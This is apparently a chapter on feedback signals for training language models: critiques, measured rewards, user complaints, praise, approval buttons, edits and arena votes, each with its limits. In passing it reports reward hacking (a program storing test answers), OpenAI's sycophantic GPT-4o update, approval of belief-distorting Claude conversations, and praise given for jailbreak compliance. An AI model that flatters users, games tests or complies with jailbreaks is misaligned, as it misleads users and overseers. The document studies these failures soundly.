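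The choice of average matters because critiques can make the revisions' rewards too uniform. If half of the first attempts pass and all of the revisions do, comparing the revisions with one another gives each an advantage of zero, but comparing them with the first attempts gives each +0.5. This method, and another that trains the model to predict its critiques, outperformed ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. But if the reward is pass or fail and the first attempts already pass, the advantage is still zero. To learn from a critique that turns a good story into an excellent one, the model needs a higher reward for the excellent one.

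### Critiques that look for faults

Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators for the single most important shortcoming of each summary. That instruction suits weak summaries, but an annotator who reads an excellent one has to report something trivial or invent a problem, and has nowhere to record what made it excellent. Song and colleagues likewise describe text feedback as a way to locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. They also note that in realistic use the exchange may end once an output is good enough, so the best outputs would draw no comment.

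A developer can reduce this bias by asking a reviewer to read D and E together and explain why E is better, even if neither has a fault. Zhang and colleagues use a similar method, in which GPT-4.1 reads the two best answers and turns the difference between them into a criterion. Reviewers can also mark the parts of an answer that a revision should keep. Otherwise a model that acts on "too long" might cut the advice about filling a jug, the sentence that made the notice excellent.

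### Measured results with no fixed top

Developers can measure the quality of some outputs directly, for example by timing a program, recording its memory use, adding up the length of a delivery route or checking a forecast against what happened. Unlike a rating from 1 to 5, these measurements have no top score for many outputs to share, so a program that runs twice as fast as the previous best still gets a better result.

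Suppose a model writes four programs that all pass their tests. The table shows each program's advantage under group-relative training for different rewards, with a reference time of 8 seconds.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 8 s | 4 s | 4 s | 1 s |
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds saved | −1.51 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +1.31 |
| Times faster | −0.81 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +1.71 |
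| Doublings of speed | −1.15 | −0.23 | −0.23 | +1.61 |

Every measured reward ranks the programs in the same order, but the developer still has to choose the scale. Rewarding seconds saved mildly encourages the two middling programs, while the other rewards discourage them. It also brings back a ceiling, since no program can save more than 8 seconds. Cutting the time from 1 second to half a second adds only 0.5 to that reward, even though it doubles the speed.

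If a failed test earns 0, a program that doesn't work will score higher than a correct one that takes 16 seconds (−1 doublings). The developer can avoid this by giving failures a lower reward than any correct program could get. The tests also have to be thorough, because a program that stores the answers to known test inputs will look extremely fast. Using fresh inputs for each measurement makes this much harder.

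Running times vary from one run to the next, so a small measured difference between two programs may be due to chance. If times vary by 5%, detecting a 1% difference takes about 390 runs of each program, by the same calculation as for complaints and comparisons. That many runs is practical for a program that finishes in a second but not for one that takes a day. Without enough runs, group-relative training can turn random differences between equally fast programs into full-sized updates, as it did with near-identical image scores.

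Even a precise measurement leaves out whatever the developer didn't measure. A faster program may be harder for colleagues to read, and the shortest delivery route may reach customers when they are out. The manager's count of calls also depends on how many residents live in the building and whether the plumbers finish on time. To show that the notice itself caused the fall from 9 calls to 2, the manager would have to randomly assign the two notices to many similar buildings.

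## What users of deployed systems report

Users of deployed systems give feedback when they complain, say thank you, press feedback buttons, edit the output or come back the next day. This feedback costs the developer almost nothing and covers requests that no test designer would think of. However, most of it is little help in telling which of two good answers was better.

### Complaints outnumber thanks

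WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, together 12.8% of the total. The imbalance is larger by message, with 27,711 messages expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 expressing satisfaction. About 94% of messages showed neither.

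Dissatisfied users mostly wanted a revision or pointed out a factual error. They complained less about style, which often separates excellent writing from adequate writing.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena site. Negative feedback was common, especially late in a conversation, and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback of some kind, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

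These shares are much higher than those in *WildFeedback*, partly because Liu and colleagues define negative feedback broadly enough to include requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which a user might make about a usable plot. By that definition, a manager who receives notice C and replies "Tell people to store water" has given negative feedback on an acceptable answer. Follow-up requests can therefore show a developer how to get from acceptable to excellent, which complaints about failures can't. But many users will stop asking once an answer is good enough, or make the last improvements themselves.

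### How reliably can a program find feedback?

Hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers give a language model each conversation and a list of patterns to look for. Shi and colleagues used nine patterns for satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision. GPT-4's agreement with human experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

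Liu and colleagues got much worse results with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on their fully labelled conversations. It correctly labelled messages as positive, negative or neither only 55% of the time, although two human annotators had agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.74.

| | Detected cases that were real | Real cases that the model detected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | 30% | 58% |
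| Praise | 26% | 32% |

If a developer used this detector to collect praised answers, most of the answers collected would not have been praised. An older prompt found all the praise, and 70% of the messages it labelled as praise did contain praise, but it labelled so many neutral messages as complaints that its overall accuracy was only 30%.

The scores in this test also imply that about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback. If so, a program that always answered "no feedback" would have been right more often than GPT-4o-mini. The three-quarters figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own hand counts, so it remains uncertain how often messages contain feedback.

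### Why praise doesn't fill the gap

Users' praise does not always indicate an excellent answer. Liu and colleagues took the requests that preceded praise or complaints and scored them from 0 to 1 on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In the LMSYS data, requests whose answers drew praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those that drew complaints and 0.31 for a random sample. Many of the praised answers came from attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, known as "jailbreaking". The users praised the model for complying, to encourage it to go further.

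In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise scored slightly above the random sample, at 0.33 against 0.31, and were much more likely to involve creative work. Praise there may well have followed good answers. A developer who learned from praise in both collections would reward good stories and safety violations alike.

Sincere thanks also can't identify excellent answers if people give them for adequate ones too. A polite manager might write "Thanks, that's great" after receiving B, C or D, just as a lenient rater might give all three a 5.

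### Training on what users say

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests per condition, then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers. In one condition, they gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint about the original answer before it wrote a new one. A separate method, KTO, used no new answers and instead made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

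The table shows the results for WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions scored out of 10, and WildBench contains longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
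| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on WildBench it was clearly worse than ignoring them. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaints again lowered both WildBench scores and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

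Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. An answer written after a complaint includes things the user asked for only later, so a model trained to imitate it learns to guess at unstated wishes. If one manager complains that a notice lacks a phone number, a model trained on the revised notice may add phone numbers for managers who asked for a single sentence.

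Shi and colleagues had more success with the same source of conversations. They summarised each user's complaints as preferences, had GPT-4 write an answer that followed them, and trained models to prefer that answer to the one the user had complained about. The length-adjusted win rate of Phi 3, a small model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.5% after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preferences from GPT-4. Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6%) than with the preferences drawn from users' complaints (39.4%).

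However, UltraFeedback draws its requests from various instruction data sets, so part of any advantage over it may come from the choice of requests rather than from the users' complaints. Liu and colleagues included a control that could reveal this, new answers to random requests from the same conversations, and it outperformed the complaint-based answers on the harder benchmark.

### A task where user feedback worked

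*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports a large improvement from conversation alone. A person and a model looked at the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. The person might respond with "good", "not that one" or a new description. After each round of games, the researchers had the original version of the model judge from the conversations which selections had received positive feedback, then trained the model on those selections.

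Over six rounds, the share of games that ended with the right selection rose from 31% to 82%. The untrained model scored 33% when the researchers tested it again in the final round, so the gain didn't come from people getting better at the game.

Feedback was easy to interpret here because each reply concerned a single action with a clear goal. More than 90% of the selections that the model classified as positive had received a positive or neutral reply. "Good" usually meant that the selection was right, whereas "great" in an open conversation might refer to the tone, the facts or a broken safety rule.

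Training on positive feedback alone worked better than adding negative feedback, although the two approaches also used different training algorithms. Chen and colleagues point out that negative feedback doesn't indicate what to do instead, which is also a weakness of training on wrong answers alone. The experiment shows that users can teach a model to make correct selections, but it doesn't show that they can teach it to produce excellent outputs, because a selection is either right or wrong.

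### Approval buttons and the sycophancy episode

Many chatbots let users rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings don't have the same bias towards complaints, and on ChatGPT thumbs-up far outnumber thumbs-down. A developer could easily take this approval as the missing evidence about good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave user approval more weight.

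In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other changes. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the launch on April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

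OpenAI explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes in its GPT-4o update together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, the episode can't show how much harm the feedback buttons did by themselves.

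OpenAI's experience shows that more approval data wouldn't have solved the problem. Some bad answers got high approval, just as the proxy in the earlier theorem ranked the worst 1% highest. OpenAI's tests with users couldn't reveal this because they measured the same approval that had probably helped cause it. The expert testers noticed something wrong, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their doubts.

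Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar conflict in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory or wrote every message the user sent to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

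Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or judgement, and many of these users expressed regret. So approval can reveal a bad answer only once the user has noticed that something is wrong.

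A reward model doesn't necessarily inherit the whole bias. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of these problematic answers much, so the preference model neither favored them nor filtered them out.

### Hearts and return visits

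Some signals might distinguish excellent answers from acceptable ones because people give them only to answers they especially like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) studied one such signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can put on a message. The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would return. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and cheerful people may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

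Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained a language model on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to different versions. Giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised it by 28%.

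The version with more hearts had a bubblier tone and a lower helpfulness score. Under strong pressure, training also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People tend to send hearts in companionable chats or to end a conversation warmly, so the reward model had learned to predict warmth more than quality. That makes it little help to someone who needs excellent practical writing, such as a manager's notice about the water.

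Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so hearts also have the same statistical weakness as rare complaints. By the earlier formula, detecting a 28% increase at that rate takes about 230,000 messages per version, and detecting a 9.7% increase takes about 1.7 million. A company of Meta's size can collect that many.

### Edits, accepted suggestions and merged code

People also reveal their opinion of an output by what they do with it. Suppose the manager reviews each notice and makes any needed edits before posting it. The manager changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in A, moves the line with the time to the top in B, adds a sentence about storing water to C, and leaves D unchanged. The edits to B and C show what would make an acceptable notice better, and each gives the developer an improved version that can be used for training.

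But the size of an edit is a poor measure of quality. Notice A is wrong and needs only one new word, while C is adequate and needs a whole sentence, so a developer who rewarded small edits would rank A above C. An untouched notice might be excellent, or the manager might have been too busy to improve it. Before developers can use edits as a reward, a person or a model has to judge what each one corrected.

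Programmers' responses to a suggestion can be tracked for longer. They may accept it in their code editor, keep it after an hour's work, merge it into the shared project and still be using it a year later. Each step is a pass/fail signal with a different threshold. Acceptance may mean only that the suggestion looked right at a glance, while merging requires a reviewer who is willing to maintain it. A program can pass every test and still duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or be too tangled for anyone else to change.

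A higher threshold leaves more room for improvement. Suppose 90% of a model's programs pass their tests but reviewers would merge only 60%. By the earlier formula for pass/fail feedback, perfect training on the tests could raise the win rate over the starting model to at most 55%, while perfect training on the reviewers' decisions could raise it to 70% if those decisions reflect quality. Neither signal ranks the programs that reviewers would merge.

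Later signals depend on more than the output. A reviewer may reject excellent code because the project no longer needs the feature, or accept poor code because of a deadline. Code may survive for years because nobody dares to change it. These signals are most useful when the developer knows why someone rejected or changed the code.

### Public votes

A vote on a public site such as Arena can separate two answers that both clear the threshold. Rating systems that allow ties usually count one as half a win. In the Elo system, for example, each result changes a model's rating $R$ by

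$$\Delta R = K(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the change. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. With $K = 32$, a tie therefore costs it 4.5 points, and the opponent gains the same amount.

This makes sense only if a tie shows that the models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested that assumption on three sets of real votes, in which ties made up 30% to 40% of the results. The ratings predicted results 1% to 3% more accurately when ties didn't change them, even though this meant ignoring about a third of the data.

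Many ties seem to result from the kind of request. Voters were 37% more likely to declare a tie on very easy requests and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. If a resident asks what day the water will be off, two models of very different ability will both answer "Thursday", so a tie doesn't show which model would write the better notice about the shutoff.

A "both are good" button records that both answers met the voter's standard, which a plain preference doesn't show. If voters often press it for a certain type of request, that type no longer separates strong models, and developers can replace it with harder requests or send it to experts. Counting "both are good" and "both are bad" as the same kind of tie would lose this information.

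Voters may also favour long or heavily formatted answers for reasons other than quality, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done. A common correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{h} + \gamma\,(\ell_i - \ell_j)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, estimated from many votes. Further terms can account for headings, lists and bold text. The corrected ranking uses only the qualities $q$, as if all answers had the same style.

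This correction can remove credit for real quality along with bias. Notice D is longer than C because it tells residents to store water, which is also why it is better. With a gap of 25 points and $h = 10$, voters would prefer D 92% of the time. If the model attributed three fifths of that gap to length, D's predicted win rate at equal length would fall to 73%. The developer can't tell from votes alone how much of the preference for long answers is bias, and would have to vary length while keeping the content fixed, for example by padding C without adding advice.

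### What observation can't settle

A developer who compares this month's feedback with last month's also has to consider who responded and what they asked for. Suppose 80% of requests to an old model are easy, and users approve of 95% of its answers to easy requests but only 50% of its answers to hard ones. Its overall approval is 86%. A new model raises the two approval rates to 97% and 60%, and users respond by bringing harder work, so that half of the requests are now hard. Overall approval falls to 78.5%, although the new model is better at both kinds of request.

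Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with a potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't fully explain why. The model may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. They also suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to report, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

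Assigning users to versions at random, as Meta did, solves part of this problem. Both versions then receive similar users and requests, so a difference in feedback must come from the versions. But a warmer model might lead more satisfied people to press a button without giving better answers. To find out what users who leave no feedback think, the developer has to contact a random sample of them, and some still won't reply.

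Ordinary records also contain only the answer that the user received. A manager who got C and posted it without comment might have been just as happy with D, or might have greatly preferred it but not known that such a notice was possible. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their data, which doesn't show how users would have rated a less agreeable reply. The developer can learn this only by showing people the alternative. Even then, the manager chooses before posting, so the choice doesn't show which notice would have led to fewer calls on Thursday.
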